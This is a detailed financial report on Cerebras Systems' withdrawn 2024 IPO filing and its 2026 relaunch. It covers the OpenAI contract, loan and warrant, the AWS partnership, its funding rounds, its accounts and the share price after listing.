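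Withdrawing may also have made it slightly easier for Cerebras to talk about its business. A company with a public S-1 has to be careful about interviews and press releases that could promote its shares, and Feldman was discussing possible IPO investors with reporters that week. But a company planning another IPO still has to be careful, and none of the news reports on the withdrawal mentioned an SEC objection to the round or its publicity.

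## What did Cerebras change between the withdrawal and March 2026?

Within six months of withdrawing its S-1, Cerebras had a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, a partnership with Amazon, another $1 billion in private funding and a new lead bank. It could have arranged nearly all of this without withdrawing the filing. The withdrawal mattered mainly because it let SEC staff review a new prospectus confidentially while the business was still changing.

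### The December draft and the March headlines

Cerebras submitted its new draft on Monday 22 December 2025, 80 days after the withdrawal, according to Renaissance Capital. BDO, the auditor Cerebras had dismissed in November, dated its letter to the SEC the same day. The previous Friday, Wang had reported that Cerebras might file as soon as the following week and aimed to list in the second quarter of 2026.

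Some accounts date the filing to March 2026 because the relaunch was back in the news that month. In Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026), published on 6 March, unnamed sources described an offering of about $2 billion that could come as soon as April. One of them said Cerebras had filed new paperwork, which must have been the confidential draft, because the public S-1 did not appear until 17 April. SEC staff had already had the draft for more than ten weeks.

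Between October and December 2025, Cerebras replaced its auditor and agreed the main terms of a very large sale to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing* (2025) suggested that the end of the national security review had cleared the way for the new filing. But that review ended in March 2025, so it does not explain why Cerebras was ready to file in December and not in October.

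### What did Cerebras know about the OpenAI deal in October?

Suresh (2026), in *OpenAI Partners With Cerebras For 750 MW Computing Power Deal Through 2028*, reported that the OpenAI and Cerebras teams had met frequently since 2017. According to the news site The American Bazaar, Feldman said talks about a deal began in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open-source models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs. Podcast Digest's *The Story Behind Cerebras' $63 Billion IPO*, a summary of a later interview with Feldman, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called in the middle of that summer to say he now saw the importance of fast inference.

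Just before Thanksgiving, Cerebras and OpenAI signed a term sheet, a short summary of the main terms that precedes the full contract. Feldman gave CNBC that date, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity* (2026). Podcast Digest dates the term sheet to 26 November, the day before the holiday, and the full agreement to 24 December. Cerebras's final prospectus dates the agreement only to December, but the warrant Cerebras gave OpenAI at the same time expires on 24 December 2035, probably ten years to the day after the signing.

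The deal took months of talks before the term sheet, then another four weeks to reach the full agreement. The podcast No Priors describes it as coming together in four weeks, which leaves out the earlier talks.

When Cerebras withdrew its S-1 on 3 October, it had been negotiating with OpenAI for one or two months, and a term sheet was still 54 days away. Its managers knew that a very large customer was interested, but they could not have known that it would sign.

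The talks with OpenAI gave Cerebras a possible reason to wait that it did not mention in October, since its shares would probably sell for much more after a deal than before one. An IPO during the talks would also have been legally awkward, because investors might later have complained that the company had left out something important. No direct evidence shows that either reason influenced the withdrawal, and Cerebras could have waited for a deal without withdrawing its registration.

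### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI and Cerebras announced the deal on 14 January 2026. OpenAI would use 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras would host and install in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Data centre companies often measure capacity by the electricity the machines can draw. OpenAI's 750 megawatts was almost 19 times the 40 megawatts that Cerebras was planning for Abu Dhabi.

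In January, unnamed sources valued the contract at more than $10 billion. In April, The Information reported a value of more than $20 billion, which neither company had confirmed, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Files for IPO as Reports Tie OpenAI to Multibillion-Dollar Deal*. The founders' letter in Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then gave the same figure. Cerebras did not explain why it was higher than the January figure, which may have been a cautious estimate. At $20 billion, the contract was worth about 39 times the company's 2025 revenue, or roughly $27 million per megawatt.

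Cerebras has three years to install the machines, a period that press reports often describe as the time over which the money is spent. Each batch of capacity then has its own term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five. If Cerebras delivers 50 megawatts in mid-2027 on a three-year term, it has to build the machines and find the space and electricity before then. It would normally record the revenue gradually from mid-2027 to mid-2030, or to mid-2032 if OpenAI extends the term. A batch delivered at the end of 2028 could still be earning revenue in 2033.

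OpenAI has to pay for the 750 megawatts once Cerebras delivers them, even if OpenAI doesn't use them. It also reimburses some data centre costs. It has an option, but no obligation, to buy another 1.25 gigawatts for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

In return, Cerebras must deliver the capacity by fixed dates, across a specified number of data centres, each above a minimum size. If it is late, or if the service fails too often, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement. Cerebras also accepted limits on selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors, which the prospectus does not list. These limits are a drawback for a company trying to win more AI developers as customers.

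### How the loan and the warrant work

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion in January 2026 to help pay for engineering, manufacturing and data centres. Like G42's advance payments in 2024, the loan helped finance equipment that the customer would use.

The interest rate is 6%, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. Cerebras can repay in cash or by providing computing capacity, equipment or services. OpenAI waives the interest on any part of the debt repaid with computing capacity. Regular repayments start after Cerebras delivers the first 250 megawatts and continue for three years, with a final deadline at the end of 2032.

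If Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole loan balance at once. OpenAI could also take control of the account that holds the loan money. Cerebras could therefore lose its largest contract and have to find up to $1 billion at about the same time.

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 33,445,026 shares for $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. OpenAI earns that right in stages.

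| What has to happen | Shares | Part of the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (January 2026) | 4,459,337 | 13% |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 | 17% |
| Agreed delivery dates for computing capacity arrive, up to 2 gigawatts in total | 23,411,518 | 70% |

OpenAI gets the full number of shares only if it uses its whole option and buys 2 gigawatts. This makes most of the warrant a volume discount that Cerebras pays in shares. At $89.02 a share, the price private investors paid in early 2026, all the shares would be worth about $3.0 billion. Two gigawatts would cost about $53 billion at the rate of the first 750 megawatts, so the discount would be around 6%. The discount grows if the share price rises, and existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the company.

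The first step is different, because OpenAI received those shares for making the loan. They were worth about $397 million at the same price, which makes the $1 billion loan considerably more expensive for Cerebras than the 6% interest alone. But Cerebras negotiated the loan, warrant and purchase together, and may have accepted costly financing to get the sale.

### Amazon's part of the business

On 13 March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, announced a partnership with Cerebras to divide inference between two kinds of chip (Amazon, 2026).

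A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It can work on all the words at once, so this stage mostly needs arithmetic. The model then produces its answer in the memory-limited stage, called decode. AWS will use its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines for decode, connected by a fast network. Customers will use the combined system through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models.

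Cerebras benefits because its machines will spend all their time on the stage that suits them best, and it will gain access to AWS's many customers without having to sign up each one. The machines will be in AWS's data centres, so Cerebras does not have to find the space and power. But it will supply only half of the system, and AWS will control the relationship with the customer.

AWS executive David Brown predicted that the service, which had not yet launched, would be "an order of magnitude faster" than existing services.

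The commercial terms were much less settled than OpenAI's. The companies had signed a term sheet with binding terms on pricing, exclusivity and minimum capacity, and a binding multi-year first lease. Cerebras warned in its final prospectus, two months after the announcement, that the companies still had to negotiate the full agreements and might not succeed. It did not give a total value for the deal.

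AWS will also receive a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each, or almost $270 million for all of them, so its warrant is valuable only if the share price is above $100. Most of the shares become available only if AWS buys far more than the first lease covers. No published account dates the start of these talks, and there is no sign that Cerebras knew of a likely AWS deal when it withdrew its S-1.

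### An inference company that still mostly sold machines

Feldman and his co-founders wrote in the founders' letter that the market had not been ready for their early systems, but that demand for fast inference had changed this. They presented Cerebras as a supplier to AI developers and cloud companies. ION Analytics reported in early 2026 that the company was describing itself to investors as a specialist in inference infrastructure rather than a conventional rival to GPU makers.

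The contracts support that description better than the 2025 accounts do. Machine sales made up 70% of revenue in 2025, down from 73% in 2024, and were still 71% in the last quarter. Revenue from cloud and other services almost doubled, to $151.6 million, but part of the increase came from support for machines Cerebras had sold to G42 and MBZUAI.

The inference service was already in use before the withdrawal. 20VC wrote in October 2025 that Cerebras was processing trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) a month. But the service had not yet earned enough to change Cerebras's revenue mix, and the OpenAI deal contributed no revenue in 2025.

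The new business also required commitments that a company that only sells machines can mostly avoid. In late 2025 Cerebras signed data centre leases with minimum payments of about $344 million, due to start in 2026. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease in Canada that will cost at least about $2.2 billion, more than four times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI commits to each batch for at most five years, so if Cerebras uses the Canadian site for OpenAI, it may need another customer for the second half of the lease.

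An S-1 from 2024 could not have prepared investors for obligations on this scale. Cerebras was right that it needed a new description of its business, but it was only after the withdrawal that it signed the contracts that made this so clear.

### The Series H, the share classes and the banks

Cerebras raised another $1 billion from private investors in its Series H round. According to the final prospectus, investors signed the purchase agreement in January 2026 and Cerebras received the money that month. The round is usually dated to February. Investors bought 11,394,059 shares at $89.02 each, almost two and a half times the Series G price about four months earlier.

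ION Analytics reported a valuation of $23 billion. At that valuation, Cerebras sold about 4.4% of the company, compared with 13.6% in September for a slightly larger sum. The agreement with OpenAI is the most obvious reason for the higher price, though investors may also have become more confident about inference in general.

Cerebras received $2 billion in a single month from the Series H and OpenAI's loan, so it did not urgently need cash from an IPO. One of ION Analytics' sources said the company had "lots of optionality", meaning that it could choose when to list.

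The deals with OpenAI, G42 and AWS all used Class N shares, which carry no votes. Cerebras had already proposed non-voting shares for G42 in September 2024 to satisfy the national security committee. By the end of 2025, it was using them more generally to reward business partners without giving them a say in how the company was run. Cerebras had authorised 37.1 million Class N shares by then, and the warrants for OpenAI and G42 covered 35.3 million of them. The landlord of the Canadian data centre also bought $15 million worth.

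Cerebras also planned two classes of voting shares for the IPO. The public would buy Class A shares with one vote each, while existing shareholders would hold Class B shares with 20 votes each. The new investors would own about 14% of the company but have less than 1% of the votes.

In February the board also gave Feldman and the chief technology officer, Sean Lie, rights to a combined 9 million shares. They will receive a third of the shares if the company's market value reaches $75 billion after the IPO, another third at $150 billion and the rest at $250 billion. The lowest target was more than three times the Series H valuation.

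Cerebras chose Morgan Stanley to lead the new offering. It kept Citigroup and Barclays, which had been due to manage the first IPO, and listed them next on the cover of the prospectus. The full list grew from 11 banks to 14. Cerebras gave no reason for the change. Morgan Stanley has long experience of large technology IPOs. Its lending arm also arranged a credit facility for Cerebras in April, initially of up to $250 million for guarantees to data centre landlords and developers, but it is not clear whether the loan influenced the choice.

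### Early meetings with investors

US rules let a company discuss a possible IPO with large professional investors before it publishes an S-1. Bankers call this "testing the waters". The company can learn what investors doubt about its business and roughly what they might pay, but it cannot yet take orders for shares.

ION Analytics reported that Cerebras had already started these meetings in early 2026. One source said the banks wanted to be confident about the valuation before going ahead. Cerebras was hard to value by comparison because few listed companies resembled it and its private valuation had almost tripled since September. Another source had seen estimates of close to $1 billion in revenue for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure.

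Bloomberg reported in March that Cerebras would hold more meetings with analysts and investors that month. By then Cerebras could discuss a signed contract with OpenAI, and the AWS announcement came a week after the report. In October it could have told investors only that it expected growth in inference and, at most, that it was still in talks with OpenAI.

### What did the withdrawal make possible?

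Cerebras did not need to withdraw its S-1 to negotiate with OpenAI or AWS, create share classes, hire Morgan Stanley or meet investors. It had already raised the Series G while the old S-1 was on file, so it could probably have raised the Series H the same way. It could also have added the new description of its business by amending the S-1.

The clearest advantage of starting again was that the SEC could review the draft while other work continued. Cerebras submitted it two days before reportedly signing the OpenAI agreement and 99 days before KPMG finished auditing the 2025 accounts. Amending the old S-1 in December would have made public the 2024 accounts, which showed Cerebras's heavy dependence on G42, and possibly an unsigned deal with OpenAI.

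Cerebras could instead have kept the old S-1 on file and amended it in April, once the 2025 accounts were ready. Investors would have seen only the newer figures, but SEC staff would not have started reviewing the largely rewritten document until then, and the IPO would probably have come months later. With the confidential draft, Cerebras took 17 days after the audit ended to publish its new S-1, and it sold shares less than four weeks later.

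The withdrawal also slightly simplified the Series H, because Cerebras had no active public S-1 in January that could have counted as advertising to private investors.

Confidential filing hid the contents of the draft much better than it hid the plan to go public. Wang reported the filing before it happened, and by early March the press had reported the lead bank, the approximate size of the offering and the possible month of the listing. None of these reports included the 2025 accounts or the terms of the OpenAI warrant.

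## Did the second prospectus fix the weaknesses of the first?

The second prospectus fixed some of the first's weaknesses. By spring 2026 Cerebras had recent audited accounts and export licences for its newer machines, and it no longer had a large share sale to G42 waiting for government approval. But two Abu Dhabi customers still supplied 86% of its revenue, its financial controls were still weak, and its operations still lost money even though it reported a profit. Investors bought the shares at $185 each in May 2026, and by the end of November the price had fallen by almost half.

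The table compares the September 2024 prospectus with the final version of the second one, which Cerebras issued on 13 May 2026.

| | 2024 prospectus | 2026 prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Latest full-year revenue | $78.7 million (2023) | $510.0 million (2025) |
| Largest customers | G42: 83% of revenue in 2023, 87% in the first half of 2024 | MBZUAI 62% and G42 24% in 2025 |
| Operating loss | $41.8 million (first half of 2024) | $145.9 million (2025) |
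| Net result | $66.6 million loss (first half of 2024) | $237.8 million profit (2025) |
| Contracted future revenue | $1.43 billion promised by G42 | $24.6 billion, mostly from OpenAI |
| Foreign ownership | G42 due to buy $335 million of shares, under review | Purchase cancelled; G42 received about 1.6% through warrants |
| Export licences for Abu Dhabi | CS-2 machines, for G42 | CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 machines, for G42 and MBZUAI |
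| Auditor | BDO | KPMG for 2025, BDO for 2024 |
| Material weaknesses | Two | The same two, one of them wider |

### G42's shares, export licences and financial controls

Investors in 2026 no longer had to guess whether the US government would let G42 buy a large stake. G42 did receive more shares, but as a reward for being a customer. Cerebras gave G42 one warrant in December 2025 and another in April 2026, the month Cerebras published its new S-1. The second warrant covered 1,655,975 non-voting shares at one cent each, and G42 exercised it immediately. The two warrants gave G42 about 3.5 million non-voting shares, worth $650 million at the IPO price.

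The export licences were a clearer improvement. In 2024 Cerebras had a licence only for a model it no longer sold. By 2026 it could ship its current machines and the next generation to both of its main customers in the United Arab Emirates. The licences require Cerebras and the buyers to follow strict security rules. If either side breaks those rules, the US government can revoke the licences, even after Cerebras has built the machines.

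Cerebras had not fixed its financial controls. It found the same two material weaknesses when it prepared its 2025 accounts: too little accounting expertise and poor controls over its computer systems. The shortage of expertise now also affected how it accounted for data centre equipment, which had become one of its largest assets.

The weaknesses were present in both years, but KPMG finished the 2025 audit in 90 days, while BDO took 261 days to finish the 2024 audit. This weakens the argument that the weaknesses made the 2024 audit late, though they may have slowed BDO down.

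### Did Cerebras have a broader customer base?

G42's share of revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but that drop overstates the reduction in risk. G42's spending fell by only about half, from roughly $247 million to $122 million, and MBZUAI more than made up the difference by spending about $316 million.

The two customers, G42 and MBZUAI, are closely connected. Cerebras disclosed that accounting rules treat them as related parties to each other, and MBZUAI's $350 million order in 2024 had counted toward G42's own purchase commitment. Both are in Abu Dhabi and need the same kind of export licence, so a political dispute or a change in export rules could affect both at once. Their combined share of revenue is the useful figure for an investor worried about that risk, and at 86% it was about the same as G42's share alone the year before.

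All other customers together spent about $71 million in 2025, up roughly 64% from about $44 million in 2024. Total revenue grew faster, by 76%. The $44 million would include any purchases by MBZUAI in 2024, so sales outside Abu Dhabi may have grown by more than 64%, but they were still a small part of the business.

The money customers owed Cerebras was also concentrated. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 78% of it. A year earlier, G42 had owed 91%.

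Cerebras's future revenue still depended heavily on one customer, now OpenAI instead of G42. AI Tech & Business' *Cerebras files for IPO with 20x revenue growth* put the backlog of signed orders at $24.6 billion, including $20 billion from OpenAI. That was about 81% of the backlog, close to G42's share of revenue in 2024.

Cerebras also expected to record only about 15% of the backlog, or $3.7 billion, as revenue in roughly the first two years. If those years are 2026 and 2027, most of the $3.7 billion would have to come in 2027, because the company now expects less than $1 billion in 2026.

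Observers disagreed about whether the OpenAI contract had reduced Cerebras's earlier customer concentration. The technology site 7wData wrote that it had, but the chip research firm TechInsights wrote in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that customer concentration and geopolitics "remain unaddressed".

OpenAI is an American company, so selling to it in the United States raises neither the export problem nor the ownership concerns that G42 did. But its commitment depends on Cerebras delivering on time. In 2024 investors mainly had to worry that G42 would not order the rest of what it had promised, while in 2026 they also had to consider whether Cerebras, with $510 million in revenue, could build data centres fast enough to earn $20 billion.

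OpenAI had also become a customer, source of cash and prospective large shareholder, as G42 had been. A dispute with OpenAI could therefore do as much damage as one with G42 could have done in 2024.

Cerebras argued that new customers would make its revenue more stable, but it expected OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI to provide "a substantial portion" of revenue and warned that a limited number of customers would continue to drive its sales. It also acknowledged that the limits on selling to OpenAI's competitors could make it harder to diversify.

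Cerebras has signed more partners since the IPO. In November 2026 it announced an agreement with Microsoft, and Feldman told CNBC that revenue from it could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Microsoft could become a large customer that is neither OpenAI nor based in Abu Dhabi, but any revenue from it would first appear in the 2027 accounts.

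### Where did the 2025 profit come from?

Cerebras's $237.8 million profit came from a $363.3 million non-cash gain, recorded because G42's share purchase failed. The table shows the effect on its results, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Loss or gain on the promised shares | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
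| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net result** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |
| Remove the loss or gain on the promised shares | +401.3 | −363.3 |
| Add back employees' pay in shares | +58.6 | +49.8 |
| **Adjusted loss** | **−21.8** | **−75.7** |

The net result improved by $719 million from 2024 to 2025, but it would have worsened without the effect of the promised shares, which made 2024 look much worse and 2025 much better. The operating loss grew by 44% and the adjusted loss more than tripled.

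The adjusted loss leaves out employees' pay in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stakes. The net result without the one-time gain, a loss of $125.5 million, might be a fairer measure of 2025.

Cerebras made a profit of $309.5 million in the second quarter of 2025, when it recorded the gain, and lost between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other three quarters. Without the gain, it would have lost about $54 million in the second quarter as well.

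Some news reports gave the 2025 profit as about $88 million. That figure is also in the prospectus, but it measures only the part of the profit that belonged to holders of common stock. Before the IPO, most of Cerebras's shares were preferred shares, whose owners were entitled to take part in the company's profits. To calculate earnings per common share, accountants first had to set aside the preferred holders' part:

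- Cerebras's net profit was $237.8 million.
- The preferred holders' part was $150.0 million.
- That left $87.9 million for common shareholders, or $1.64 for each of an average of 53.6 million common shares.

The $87.9 million is therefore not a more cautious estimate of the company's profit, and it still includes part of the G42 gain. The preferred shares became common shares at the IPO, so the split did not affect investors who bought then. Cerebras also published earnings of $0.48 a share, a figure that treated the preferred shares as already converted and included the cost of some employee share awards.

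7wData compared the $88 million profit, which is the figure for common shareholders, with a 2024 loss of $481.6 million, which is not. The matching 2024 figure was a loss of $484.8 million. The difference is small in this case, but comparing different lines of the accounts across years could easily lead a reader to misread the trend.

### The cost of running a cloud service

The operating loss grew partly because Cerebras moved into inference. In 2024 cloud and other services had a gross margin of about 61%, compared with 35% on machines. In 2025 the margin on services fell to 30%, because Cerebras was paying for data centres before it had enough customers to fill them. The margin on machines rose to 43%.

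The new business also had weaknesses that were not in the 2024 prospectus. Cerebras disclosed that it had been in disputes with data centre providers and had given customers credits or refunds after its service failed.

The costs continued after the IPO. Quartz (2026) reported that finance chief Robert Komin warned in June 2026 that renting capacity from other companies would reduce the gross margin on cloud services by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of the year. Cerebras was aiming for a long-term gross margin of at least 60%.

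### The IPO and the results since

Demand for the shares was strong. Cerebras announced a price range of $115 to $125 on 4 May 2026. A week later it raised the range to $150 to $160 in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on 13 May it set the price at $185, 48% above the top of the first range.

The sale of 30 million shares raised $5.55 billion, or about $5.4 billion after costs. Some reports, including The Energy Mag (2026), give $6.4 billion, which includes another 4.5 million shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. The Energy Mag called the IPO the largest semiconductor IPO in history.

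Fortune reported that the shares closed their first day up almost 70%. That suggests Cerebras could have charged more, because at the closing price the 30 million shares were worth nearly $4 billion more than it received for them. But on 11 November the shares closed about 45% below the IPO price and 74% below the record high from their first day, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). Those figures imply a peak of roughly $390 and a November price of about $102.

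The shares have since risen sharply twice. They gained 17% after the third-quarter results and the Microsoft deal (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*), but were back at about $100 by the end of November. On 1 December Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia, its largest competitor, in which Nvidia's systems will process users' prompts and Cerebras's will generate the answers, the same division of work as in the Amazon partnership. The shares were trading at $126 that morning, up 27%, and CNBC later put the gain at more than 19%, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). The next day the German financial site finanzen.net noted in *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026) that the shares were still below the IPO price.

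The business grew quickly during this time but did not repeat its 2025 profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras lost $14.0 million on revenue of $193.4 million (GamesBeat, *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*, 2026). In the third quarter, it lost $0.67 a share on revenue of $210.8 million, which was up 55% from a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026). Much of that loss came from $155.1 million in share-based pay for employees. Many of the share awards depended on an IPO, so Cerebras could only start recording their cost once it had listed.

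Some reports said third-quarter revenue had missed analysts' forecasts and others said it had beaten them, because they used different figures. Revenue under accounting rules was $210.8 million, slightly below forecasts. "Core" revenue, Cerebras's own measure, was $230.9 million, which was above them. Core revenue adds back the value of shares given to customers, which accounting rules deduct from revenue, and leaves out data centre costs that customers reimburse.

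Cerebras did move toward inference, as it had described in the prospectus. Cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 67% of revenue, compared with 29% a year earlier. Machine sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million over the same period. Much of the change probably came from OpenAI, since Cerebras had said the OpenAI contract would shift revenue toward the cloud.

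The company also raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue from $855 million to $865 million in June to a range of $940 million to $960 million in November, which would be about 86% more than its 2025 revenue. But in August Cerebras (2026) still forecast a core operating loss of 17% to 19% of revenue for the year.

The shares fell while the company was raising its sales forecasts. Lower margins may have disappointed investors, and other chip shares fell too. On 11 November, Nvidia was 29% below its October peak. But the fall also suggests that the price in May depended heavily on investors' enthusiasm.

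### Did waiting pay off?

Cerebras raised $1.1 billion by selling 30.4 million shares in its September 2025 private round, and $5.55 billion by selling 30 million shares in its IPO eight months later. If it had listed in autumn 2025 at a price close to the private one, it would have had to sell about five times as many shares to raise $5.55 billion.

Factors other than waiting also contributed to the difference. The share price rose from $36.23 in September to $89.02 in the private round of early 2026, and Cerebras signed the OpenAI contract between those dates. The price then doubled again by the IPO. The Amazon partnership may have helped, but some of that second rise must have come from general demand for AI shares. In the nine days before the sale, the offer price rose from a range of $115–$125 to $185, without any new accounts that would explain the increase.

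Cerebras might still have won the OpenAI contract if it had already been a listed company. Its shares would probably have risen on the news, and it could then have sold more of them at the higher price. In that case, listing early would have cost it only the price difference on the shares it sold before the news. It had already accepted a similar cost by selling 30 million shares privately in September.

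The result is also weak evidence of whether waiting was a good decision at the time. In October 2025 OpenAI had not even signed a term sheet, and Cerebras could not have known how investors would feel about AI shares the following May. If the talks had failed, Cerebras would have gone to investors in 2026 with 86% of its revenue from Abu Dhabi, a growing operating loss and a profit that came from an accounting gain.

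Investors' returns depended on when they bought. At the end of November 2026, with the shares at about $100, those who invested in September 2025 had nearly tripled their money on paper, those who invested in early 2026 were up about 12%, and those who paid $185 in the IPO had lost 46%.
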